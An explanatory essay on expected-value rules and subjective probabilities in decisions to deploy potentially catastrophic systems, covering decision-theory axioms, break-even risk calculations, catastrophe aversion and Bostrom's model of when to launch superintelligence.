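# Expected-Value Rules and Subjective Probabilities in Decisions to Deploy Systems That Could Cause Catastrophe

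## What is the expected-value rule, and how does it apply to a risky deployment?

An expected-value rule is a method for choosing between options whose results are uncertain. The decision-maker lists each option's possible outcomes, gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products for each option. The decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest total. The rule is the core of decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in a choice, and economists and insurers routinely use versions of it.

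The rule becomes contentious when one option is to deploy a new system that could cause an irreversible disaster. Governments have faced such choices with nuclear weapons, physicists with particle colliders, and companies with advanced AI systems. A new system has no long record of trials from which to estimate the chance of disaster, so the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief. The values assigned to the outcomes are also somebody's judgement. How much the calculation can justify depends on where these numbers come from and whether anyone else can check them.

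### Options, states and outcomes

Bradley's *Decision Problems* introduces the parts of a decision with the example of a person travelling to an appointment. The options are the actions available to the person, who can take the bus or walk. The states are the features of the world that the person does not control and that determine what each option leads to, here heavy or light traffic. An outcome is the result of an option in a given state. The bus arrives early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic, while walking gets the person there a little late in either. Suppose arriving early is worth 3, a little late 1 and very late 0, and heavy and light traffic are equally likely. The bus has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, compared with 1 for walking, so the person takes the bus. Walking is better if the probability of heavy traffic is above two-thirds.

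The probabilities in the expected-value rule can be subjective rather than drawn from statistics. A subjective probability, or credence, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person can have one about an event that has never happened. The values assigned to the outcomes are also subjective. Economists call them utilities, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called them desirabilities in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. On the book's first page, which Hájek quotes in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, Jeffrey wrote that probabilities and desirabilities alike "reflect the agent's actual beliefs and preferences, irrespective of factual or moral justification". Hájek adds that even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one finger does not violate decision theory. This tolerance does little harm in a choice between taking a bus and walking. But in a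 decision that could end in catastrophe, someone can follow the rule exactly and still be badly wrong, because the rule requires only that the choice fit their probabilities and utilities.

An expected value can also be a number that no possible outcome matches, so it is not a forecast. In the textbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Titelbaum imagines a baseball fan who is 30% confident that a batter will get one hit, 20% confident of two and 50% confident of three. The fan's expectation is 2.2 hits, which no batter can get. Similarly, a device with one chance in a thousand of killing a million people, and otherwise killing nobody, has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths.

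### Money, lives and desirability

An option can have a higher expected payout but a lower expected desirability. In Titelbaum's example, a person stranded on a cold night has no money and needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers either $1 outright or a coin flip that pays $2.02 or nothing. The coin flip is worth $1.01 on average. But if $1 is worth 100 units of desirability and $2.02 is worth 102, the coin flip has an expected desirability of 51 units, compared with 100 for the sure dollar.

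Expected deaths can also be a poor measure of how bad a risk is. A certain loss of 1,000 lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million have the same expected toll. But someone who thinks a million people dying at once is more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand dying, perhaps because it would also destroy a whole society, will rank the gamble as worse. That judgement changes the gamble's expected desirability but not its expected death toll. The rule therefore needs desirabilities as inputs, and a calculation in dollars or deaths is reliable only to the extent that desirability changes in proportion to them.

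The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a method for putting numbers on desirability that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. The traveller compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If that happens at a chance of three-quarters, Bangkok sits three-quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The end points are arbitrary, so Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, but 4 if they are 1 and 5. Only the relative distances between options are meaningful. The scale has no absolute zero, and without further assumptions one person's units can't be compared with another's.

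### When the choice changes the odds

Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the rule its best-known modern form, weighted each outcome by the plain probability of the state that produces it. That works for the commuter, since taking the bus hardly affects the traffic. It fails where the choice itself makes some states more likely, as a deployment usually does. Jeffrey's formula repairs this by making every probability conditional on the option:

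Des(A) = P(S₁ | A) × Des(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × Des(A and Sₙ)

Here A is an option, S₁ to Sₙ are non-overlapping states that cover every possibility, and P(S₁ | A) is the decision-maker's probability for S₁ given that they choose A. Des(A) is the option's expected desirability.

Jeffrey's own illustration was nuclear disarmament. A country is deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will follow its lead. With Titelbaum's numbers for the example, the desirabilities are:

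| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

In a section titled "Dominance, and a Fallacy", Jeffrey illustrates a fallacy in what decision theorists call dominance reasoning with an argument for nuclear disarmament. Disarming is better if war comes, because war is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and it is also better if peace holds, because weapons can go off by accident. It seems to follow that disarming is better overall.

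An advocate of deterrence will object that arming makes war less likely. Suppose this advocate puts the probability of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming then has an expected desirability of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Arming has the higher expected desirability, although disarming is better in each column of the table. Dominance reasoning compares the two rows within each column and doesn't account for how the choice between them changes the probability of war.

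The dominance argument for disarming needs the extra premise that the probabilities of war and peace are the same whichever act the country performs. Jeffrey supplied this premise in a passage quoted by the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011). An advocate of disarmament could defend it by granting that deterrence prevents some wars and replying that the weapons cause as many accidental ones. Given the values in the table, if the premise holds, the expected value of disarming is exactly 50 higher than that of arming, whatever the probability of war. Arming has the higher expected value only if disarming raises the probability of war by more than 50 percentage points. The deterrence advocate estimates a rise of 70 points, but someone who estimated 40 would disarm. They disagree about the size of that rise, which the dominance argument leaves out.

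A developer can easily make the same mistake about a dangerous technology. If building it makes disaster more likely, the developer can't justify building it by arguing that it will turn out either safe or disastrous and that in both cases it is better to have been the one who built it.

Conditional probabilities raise another difficulty, since an option can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. In *Decision*, Jeffrey discusses a hypothesis that the statistician R. A. Fisher urged others to take seriously in the 1950s, that a gene inclines people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. With Jeffrey's illustrative figures, a smoker who believes this has a 9.3% probability of cancer given that they continue and 2.5% given that they quit, even though, on this hypothesis, quitting would not improve their health. Many philosophers concluded that a decision-maker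 should count only what an option causes, and they developed causal versions of the theory. Jeffrey answered that such puzzles are not genuine decision problems, because in a genuine one the probability of the effect given the act stays fixed while the person deliberates. The two camps rarely disagree about a deployment, provided everyone takes the probabilities to describe what deploying would cause. A cautious firm's willingness to release a system may be good evidence that the system is safe, but deciding to release it does not make it safer.

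### A worked deployment

Suppose a developer has finished a powerful new system and has three options: deploy it now, delay for a year of further safety work, or withhold it for good. If the system works as hoped, the outcome is worth 1. Withholding is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −99, so it lies 99 times as far below withholding as success lies above it. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if the developer deploys now. Then:

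Deploy now: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p

The year's delay halves the risk to p/2, and it lowers the value of success to 0.9 because the benefits arrive later. Then:

Delay: (1 − p/2) × 0.9 + (p/2) × (−99) = 0.9 − 49.95p

Three advisers accept all of this and differ only about p.

| Adviser's p | Deploy now | Delay a year | Withhold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0 | Deploy |
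| 1% | 0 | **0.40** | 0 | Delay |
| 5% | −4.00 | −1.60 | **0** | Withhold |

Each adviser has applied the rule correctly, but each arrives at a different option. Setting the formulas equal gives the values of p at which the best option changes. Deploying is best when p is below about 0.2%, delaying is best from there to about 1.8%, and withholding is best above that. A difference of less than two percentage points in p can therefore change the answer from deploying to withholding, and informed people can easily differ by more than that about an unprecedented system.

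Deploying by mistake does more expected harm than withholding by mistake. A developer that follows the 5% adviser and withholds gives up an expected 0.90 if the 0.1% adviser was right, while one that follows the 0.1% adviser and deploys loses an expected 4.00 if the 5% adviser was right.

The case for delay assumes that a year's work halves the risk. If the year removed only a tenth of the risk, delaying would be best only if p were within about 0.01 percentage points of 1%, because the delay would reduce the benefit and the danger by nearly the same proportion. A proposal to delay therefore needs an estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk.

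### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the value of p at which deploying and not deploying have equal expected desirability. Write L for the size of the loss in a catastrophe, measured in units of the gain from success, and compare deployment with withholding:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × L = 0, which gives p = 1/(1 + L)

| Loss L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
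| 999 | 0.1% |
| 999,999 | 1 in a million |

When the loss L is large, the formula is approximately 1/L, so a tenfold increase in the loss cuts the tolerable probability by a factor of about ten. The developer must then distinguish between smaller probabilities. If L is 9, it is enough to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 20%, but if L is 999,999, the developer has to distinguish one chance in a million from ten in a million.

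The formula can also be used to infer a limit on how bad a developer thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose a developer believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% and deploys anyway, when the only alternative is to withhold the system. If it is following the rule, it must regard the catastrophe as at most nine times as bad as success is good. An outsider who knows the stated probability and sees the decision can calculate this upper limit on L and ask whether the developer would defend it in public.

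Under the lottery method, a person who assigns catastrophe a value of −99 is indifferent between withholding the system and taking a gamble with a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of catastrophe. Setting L at 99 is therefore the same judgement as calling a 1% risk just acceptable. A developer that derives an acceptable risk of 1% from a loss of 99 has not justified the 1% unless it has a separate reason for the 99.

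### What a critic can dispute

Two people who both accept the rule can still disagree about which options to consider. At p = 0.5%, a developer who considers only deploying and withholding will deploy, because deploying has an expected value of 0.50 and withholding has an expected value of 0. A developer who also considers the year's delay will not deploy, because delaying has an expected value of 0.65. Bradley argues that many ways of framing a decision are permissible but some are better than others, and that too sparse a framing can leave out something on which the right choice depends. But a framing that includes everything requires more judgements than anyone can make. If the decision-maker cannot identify the options, the relevant states or the consequences at all, then in Bradley's view the theory doesn't apply, though this doesn't make it false. Some new technologies may be in that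 position.

The baseline is the alternative with which deployment is compared, and changing it can reverse the answer. The break-even probability of 1% assumes that withholding leaves the world as it was. If the baseline is a year's delay, the break-even probability is only 0.2%. Suppose instead that a rival will release a similar system if the developer holds back, that the rival's system carries a 3% risk, and that success is worth 1 whoever achieves it. Withholding is then worth 1 − 100 × 0.03 = −2. Deploying at a risk of 2%, twice the original break-even probability, is worth −1 and is therefore better. But this depends on a guess that deploying will stop the rival from releasing its system. If the rival releases it anyway, the world carries both risks. Assuming that the risks are independent and that a second success adds nothing, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%,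 and deploying is worth about −3.9, which is worse than the −2 from withholding.

The expected-value rule requires other estimates besides p. Evaluating a delay requires an estimate of what a year of safety work would achieve, and comparing the system with a rival's requires an estimate of the corresponding probability for the rival's system. Each estimate can be wrong independently of the others, and a developer with a stake in the answer may be the only party with enough information to make them.

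The values are also open to challenge, and some people will refuse to supply them. They may hold that no chance of such a catastrophe is acceptable for an ordinary benefit, which amounts to rejecting every finite L. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* article considers a version of this view, that nobody should accept any chance of death for $10, and points out that people who say so would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The example gives some reason to doubt that death is beyond all trade-offs, but it does little to fix a number for L when the people who would die are not the ones choosing to take the risk.

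The expected-desirability rule treats a 1% chance of losing 99, with no loss otherwise, as just as bad as a certain loss of 0.99. Someone may agree with every entry in the table and still think the gamble is worse, because one of its outcomes is irreversible. Defenders of the rule cite theorems that derive it from conditions for consistent preferences, while critics have proposed other rules that give the worst outcomes extra weight.

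## Why should anyone follow the rule when a decision cannot be repeated?

One common defence of the expected-value rule is that it gives good results on average. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with an independent 1% chance of burning down in a year. It can expect about 100 claims a year, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 95 years out of 100. If it sets its premiums somewhat above the expected cost, it will almost certainly make money, even though it can't predict which houses will burn. This is an instance of the law of large numbers. If someone takes the same gamble n times, independently, and its expected value is μ, the probability that their average gain lies within any chosen distance of μ approaches 1 as n grows.

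Many important decisions are rarely repeated. People choose a career or a spouse a few times at most, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, and the possible outcomes differ each time. Even when a decision does recur, the trials may not be independent. A failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail, because resistant bacteria may have spread. Successive releases of a technology aren't independent either if they share a design, because a flaw in one is probably present in the others.

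The argument is weakest when one loss ends the series. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the deployment from the worked example, worth 1 if it succeeds and −99 if it ends in catastrophe, has an expected value of zero. If a developer plans 100 of these deployments in a row and a catastrophe would end the series, the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of ruin is about 63%. The expected total is still zero, but the results do not cluster around zero. The total is +100 if every deployment succeeds. Otherwise it is between −99 and 0, depending on how many deployments succeeded before the catastrophe, and there are no later rounds to recover the loss.

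The rule can still be applied in this example, because a developer who cares about the later deployments can count losing them as part of the catastrophe, which makes L larger and the tolerable risk smaller. But the rule needs a justification other than long-run averages, because a developer who may never reach the later deployments can't rely on gains and losses averaging out.

A defender of the rule might reply that luck can even out across the thousands of different decisions people make, even if none of them recurs. Some versions of the law of large numbers cover different independent gambles, provided that no single gamble is large compared with the rest combined. A decision that could kill a large part of humanity fails that condition. Under the law, a good average is also only highly probable, so anyone who relies on it has already decided to disregard improbable bad runs, and the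 dispute is about whether to disregard an improbable disaster.

### Deriving the rule from consistent preferences

Representation theorems support the rule without relying on repetition. They show that if a person's preferences between options, including uncertain ones, meet certain conditions, or axioms, the person can be described as preferring whatever has the higher expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem covers lotteries with known probabilities and has four axioms. Completeness requires the person to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Independence requires the person to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when comparing them. Continuity requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some lottery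 between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms has a utility scale on which they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is the scale that the lottery method produced for Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam. Its numbers summarise how the person would choose among gambles, so they already include the person's attitude to risk. Someone who still thinks a 1% chance of losing 99 is worse than a certain loss of 0.99 either has given the catastrophe the wrong number or rejects one of the axioms.

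Critics of the rule are most likely to reject the independence axiom. Suppose an engineer prefers design A to design B. A regulator may block the project, with the same probability and consequences whichever design the engineer submits. Independence requires the engineer to still prefer A, since the choice of design matters only if the project goes ahead.

This means that the value of a gamble changes at a constant rate with its probabilities. In the worked example, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth exactly 1, whether the cut is from 51% to 50% or from 1% to zero. In *Catastrophic Risk*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Stefánsson asks whether a constant rate is right when the outcome is a catastrophe. Eliminating a danger can seem worth more than slightly reducing a large one.

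The French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

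Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ but L₃ to L₄. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities can fit both. These people give more weight to the 1% chance of getting nothing when they could have had $2,400 for certain than when they would probably get nothing anyway. A cautious person might likewise give more weight to a catastrophic risk because a safe option was available.

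Defenders of the rule can answer that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing, because it comes with regret. If the table lists the two outcomes separately, the contradiction disappears. But if defenders may redescribe outcomes freely, the rule permits almost any pattern of preferences. Lara Buchak instead keeps the original outcomes and replaces the axiom with a weaker one.

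### Where the probabilities come from in the theorems

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, which nobody can do for an unprecedented system. Savage's theorem derives them from preferences. If a person would rather receive a prize if a coin lands heads than receive the same prize if it lands tails, they presumably think heads is more likely. Savage showed that when preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility scale. His counterpart to the independence axiom is the sure-thing principle, which requires a person comparing two acts to ignore every state in which both have the same outcome.

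To get this result, Savage had to assume that for any outcome there is an act that produces it in every state of the world, and that people have preferences about such acts. R. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that if total bliss for everyone is an outcome, there would have to be an act that brings it about even in states where a meteor wipes out the human race. The sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states, as it does in Jeffrey's disarmament example.

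Jeffrey's theory avoids both problems. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind it in 1966, using the familiar requirements of completeness, transitivity and continuity and two new ones, averaging and impartiality. Averaging requires that a prospect that could come true in either of two ways be no better than the better way and no worse than the worse. Impartiality is more technical, and in effect lets one infer from a person's preferences when they think two propositions equally probable. Jeffrey wrote that "the axiom is there because we need it" and admitted that it was less appealing in itself.

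Bolker's weaker assumptions support only a weaker conclusion. The same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that differ even on which of two events is more likely. Someone who knew all of a developer's preferences might therefore still not know how probable the developer thinks a catastrophe is. James Joyce showed that this ambiguity goes away if the theory also includes direct judgements about which events are more likely, so the developer would have to state some beliefs as well as make choices.

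### Dutch books and money pumps

The theorems don't explain why anyone should satisfy their axioms. One traditional reason is that people who violate the axioms will accept a series of bets or trades that is certain to leave them worse off.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rocket launch has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of failing, and treats these figures as fair prices for bets. The forecaster will sell for $80 a ticket that pays $100 if the launch succeeds, and for $10 a ticket that pays $100 if it fails. A bookmaker who buys both pays $90 and collects $100 whatever happens. The forecaster loses $10 because the two probabilities add up to 90% instead of 100%. No bookmaker can do this to someone whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

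A money pump is a series of trades that takes money from someone with inconsistent preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a person who prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Starting with A, the person swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small sum to swap B for A, ending up with A again but less money. Critics reply that the person could avoid this loss by foreseeing where the trades lead, or by making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson tries to rebut these objections and to defend all the axioms of expected utility in a similar way. But for continuity he finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", so that axiom has the weakest support of this kind.

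Neither argument depends on anyone offering the trades. This matters for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay out on a bet that it would happen. The sure loss is supposed to show that the person evaluates the same thing in two incompatible ways, which can be a fault even in a decision made only once. But this works only if the person agrees that it is the same thing. Someone with Allais's preferences may think that a 1% chance of nothing is worse when a certain $2,400 was on offer, and so see no inconsistency in treating the two cases differently.

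### What consistency leaves open

Consistency is a very weak test of a risk estimate, because probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be far from the truth. In the worked example, one adviser put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another put it at 5%. The bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit against either of them as long as each adviser's probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100%. The same is true of an adviser who puts the risk at one in a trillion because the developer would like it to be that low.

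The same goes for values, which the rule also takes as given. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) regards the standard theory as essentially correct, but only for a decision-maker who has reached a judgement on everything relevant and has thought through what those judgements imply. He calls this state "opinionated equilibrium" and thinks people are rarely in it. A developer with a new and poorly understood system is probably further from it than most.

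The theorems need extra premises even to reach a conclusion about a single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility gives a version of the argument due to Lyle Zynda. It assumes that the axioms are requirements of rationality. A theorem then shows that anyone who satisfies them can be represented as maximising expected utility, and the argument assumes that anyone who can be represented this way actually has the corresponding beliefs and desires. This last assumption is doubtful because the same preferences also fit a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who follows a different rule. A company's choices could therefore satisfy the axioms even if it had never estimated the risk.

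Each theorem also concerns one set of preferences at a time. A developer may give a catastrophe a value of −99, while a person living near the test site gives it −9,999. Both can satisfy every axiom. Their break-even probabilities are 1% and 0.01%, and the theorems give the neighbour no reason to accept the developer's figure. If the developer wants to impose a 0.5% risk on the neighbour, it needs an argument for its right to do so, and the consistency of its own preferences does not support that right.

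### Is some chance of catastrophe always worth taking?

Continuity is the axiom that bears most directly on catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1% but might cause human extinction. If people prefer the extra GDP to the status quo, the axiom implies that there is some probability of extinction small enough that they should go ahead. Using another theorem does not avoid this result, because Bolker's also requires continuity and Savage's has an axiom with much the same effect.

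In terms of the break-even formula, continuity is the assumption that L is finite. This is much less than a developer needs in order to justify a deployment. Continuity guarantees that some probability of catastrophe is low enough, but it might be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A developer who accepts a 1% risk is relying on the claim that L is no greater than 99, for which the axiom provides no support at all. (If losses can grow without limit, there is the separate problem that ever smaller probabilities can come to dominate the decision.)

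Stefánsson answers people who find the GDP example hard to accept with the familiar reply that they would cross a road for a $10 bill despite the risk of being killed. But a pedestrian's death leaves the rest of the world much as it was. Someone could consistently hold that this loss is finite but that the loss of everyone, including all later generations, is infinite.

However, doing nothing also leaves some chance of extinction, from an asteroid for example. If no ordinary benefit can ever compensate for a higher chance of extinction, a government must always choose the policy with the lowest chance, however slight the difference and however much poverty or illness the policy would cause. Almost every large decision has some conceivable effect on that chance, so ordinary benefits would almost never affect the choice. The road-crossing reply is better understood as a warning about this consequence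 than as evidence that L is small.

### Can catastrophe be a special kind of loss?

People who reject continuity usually want to treat catastrophes differently from other losses, so they need to say which losses are catastrophes. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed that each person has a utility threshold n, and that an outcome is catastrophic for that person if its utility is n or lower.

The expected-value rule doesn't use this threshold. Suppose the threshold n is −50. A 1% chance of −98 is then a catastrophic risk and a 2% chance of −49 is not, but the rule treats them alike because each contributes −0.98 to the total. This may seem like a defect in the rule, but the threshold has a problem too. An outcome at exactly −50 would stop being a catastrophe if it were very slightly better, and it's hard to see why such a small improvement should change how people ought to decide.

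Whether a harm falls below the threshold also depends on what counts as one outcome. Stefánsson compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people, with the 552 deaths on Austrian roads in 2010. The regional governor called the train accident a catastrophe, but few would say the same of the road deaths. Yet if the government had caused 155 more road deaths by raising the speed limit, it might be natural to count those deaths as a single outcome and call it a catastrophe. A developer could similarly avoid calling the harms from its system a catastrophe by counting them one incident at a time.

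Other definitions have different weaknesses. Ralph Keeney compared risks with the same expected number of deaths and called a risk more catastrophic if it could kill more people at once. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. As Stefánsson notes, this comparison needs precise probabilities, which nobody has for artificial intelligence or geoengineering. Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it". A sudden break in events does not by itself show that no ordinary gain could outweigh the harm, though there may be a case for a different decision rule if catastrophes are discontinuous with other losses in some important sense.

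Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, listed conditions that a catastrophe-averse rule ought to satisfy and found that no rule could satisfy them all. He concluded that people should give up "rigid" aversion to catastrophe, including the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. According to Stefánsson, Peterson also proved that aversion to catastrophe in the threshold sense violates principles weaker than the axioms of expected utility. Anyone averse to catastrophe in this sense therefore has to give up more than the continuity axiom.

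Some philosophers still defend special treatment for catastrophes. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023), whose work *Decision Theory* summarises, argue for a lexicographic rule. The decision-maker first compares options by how well they avoid catastrophe, and considers ordinary benefits only to break a tie. Stefánsson (2024) objected that where harms come in degrees, as in public health, such a rule is too sensitive to trivial differences in value. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025, and the dispute continues. Even if the objection succeeds, the rule might still be useful to people who lack the information for a full calculation.

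Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, tries to keep an absolute priority without this hypersensitivity. He proposes giving AI systems prohibitions, such as one on killing, that no amount of benefit can override. The system would calculate how badly each act is expected to violate the prohibition, round the result to the nearest multiple of some unit, and use ordinary benefits to choose between acts with the same rounded result. A drive to the supermarket is permissible because its small chance of killing someone rounds to zero. The same small chance of killing a billion people would not round to zero, because Barrington rounds the expected harm rather than the probability.

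This proposal conflicts with the sure-thing principle as well as with continuity. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. He has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths, and if Ronnie knows this, his duty forbids him to fire. If it is not in position, firing would frighten Amber and save nobody, so he should not fire if he knows that either. But when he doesn't know which chamber is in position, the 1% chance of killing her may round to zero, and the chance of saving many lives is then a reason to fire.

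Rounding also lets a developer split a forbidden risk into permitted pieces. A developer that rounded each 1% risk down to zero would go ahead with all 100 deployments in the earlier example and accept a 63% chance of ruin. Barrington proposes rounding more finely as risks accumulate, so that later acts face a stricter test. This requires a running total of the risk, and someone must still choose the rounding unit. A serious risk can round to zero if the unit is large, and the drive to the supermarket becomes impermissible again if it is very small. Choosing the unit involves much the same judgement about acceptable risk as choosing a finite value for L.

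## How has the rule been used to justify accepting a high risk of catastrophe?

An expected-value calculation can favour a very dangerous deployment when the alternative is also bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom works through such a case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where superintelligence means AI whose abilities far exceed those of people. He compares building it to heart surgery that may kill the patient at once, on a patient who will otherwise die fairly soon, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so giving it up would also lead to deaths.

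### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom's simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now, or never launch it. Without it, he gives the average living person about 40 more years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, and someone who faced it indefinitely would live about 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

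(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even formula, p = 1/(1 + L), gives the same answer. The average person loses 40 years in a catastrophe and gains 1,360 from success, so L is 40/1,360, or about 0.03. In the earlier worked deployment, L was 99 and the break-even probability was 1%. Bostrom's break-even probability is so much higher because he counts only the remaining years of people already alive, who would die within decades anyway.

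The result is far less extreme if superintelligence extends life only modestly. If people could expect to live another 60 years after a successful launch, launching would raise life expectancy only when x is below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom's general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400 in the first example. The formula gives these limits on the acceptable risk:

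| Quality of a year after launch | If people then expect 1,400 years | If people then expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Someone who doubts the 1,400 years can therefore reach almost the same limit by assuming a large enough improvement in quality of life, though nobody has data on either quantity.

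The model also assumes that everyone gets the longer life if the launch succeeds. If only one person in a hundred did, and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would rise to 53.6 years and the limit would fall to about 25%.

### How long should the launch wait?

A developer can also delay while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, and people go on dying at the ordinary rate until the launch. The best time to launch is when another moment of safety work would save no more expected life than the delay would cost. That happens when the risk has fallen to:

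p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, so a fall of 5% a year gives r = −ln(0.95), or about 0.051. If the risk is already below p*, launching immediately is the better choice in the model.

Suppose the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Waiting for the first year lowers the risk by about 2.5 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but since the launch would have succeeded only half the time, this reduces their chance of a long life by only about 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. After nearly nine years the risk is down to 32%, and another year of waiting would raise and lower each person's chance of a long life by the same amount, about 1.6 points. The best choice in the model is to launch then, at a 32% risk of killing everyone.

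The same formula gives these delays, in years, for other starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.8 |

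When the starting risk is 50%, the optimal delay is longest at a moderate rate of progress in reducing the risk. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. A short delay in this table can therefore mean launching at a high risk. If the 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the optimal choice in the model is to launch at once and accept that risk.

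### Discounting, risk aversion and the worse off

These results depend on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. Applying this rate to Bostrom's go/no-go model lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97% to about 44%.

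Bostrom adds discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion to the timing model one after another. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, his formulas give:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 3% discount rate | 15.3 years | 23% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| The same, with risk aversion | about 9 years | 31% |

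Discounting lengthens the delay here because it shrinks the distant gain but leaves the near-term danger at almost full weight. If life after the launch would be much better, a higher discount rate can shorten the delay, because impatient people want that life sooner. But in this example, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above about 52%, because waiting would make people more likely to reach it.

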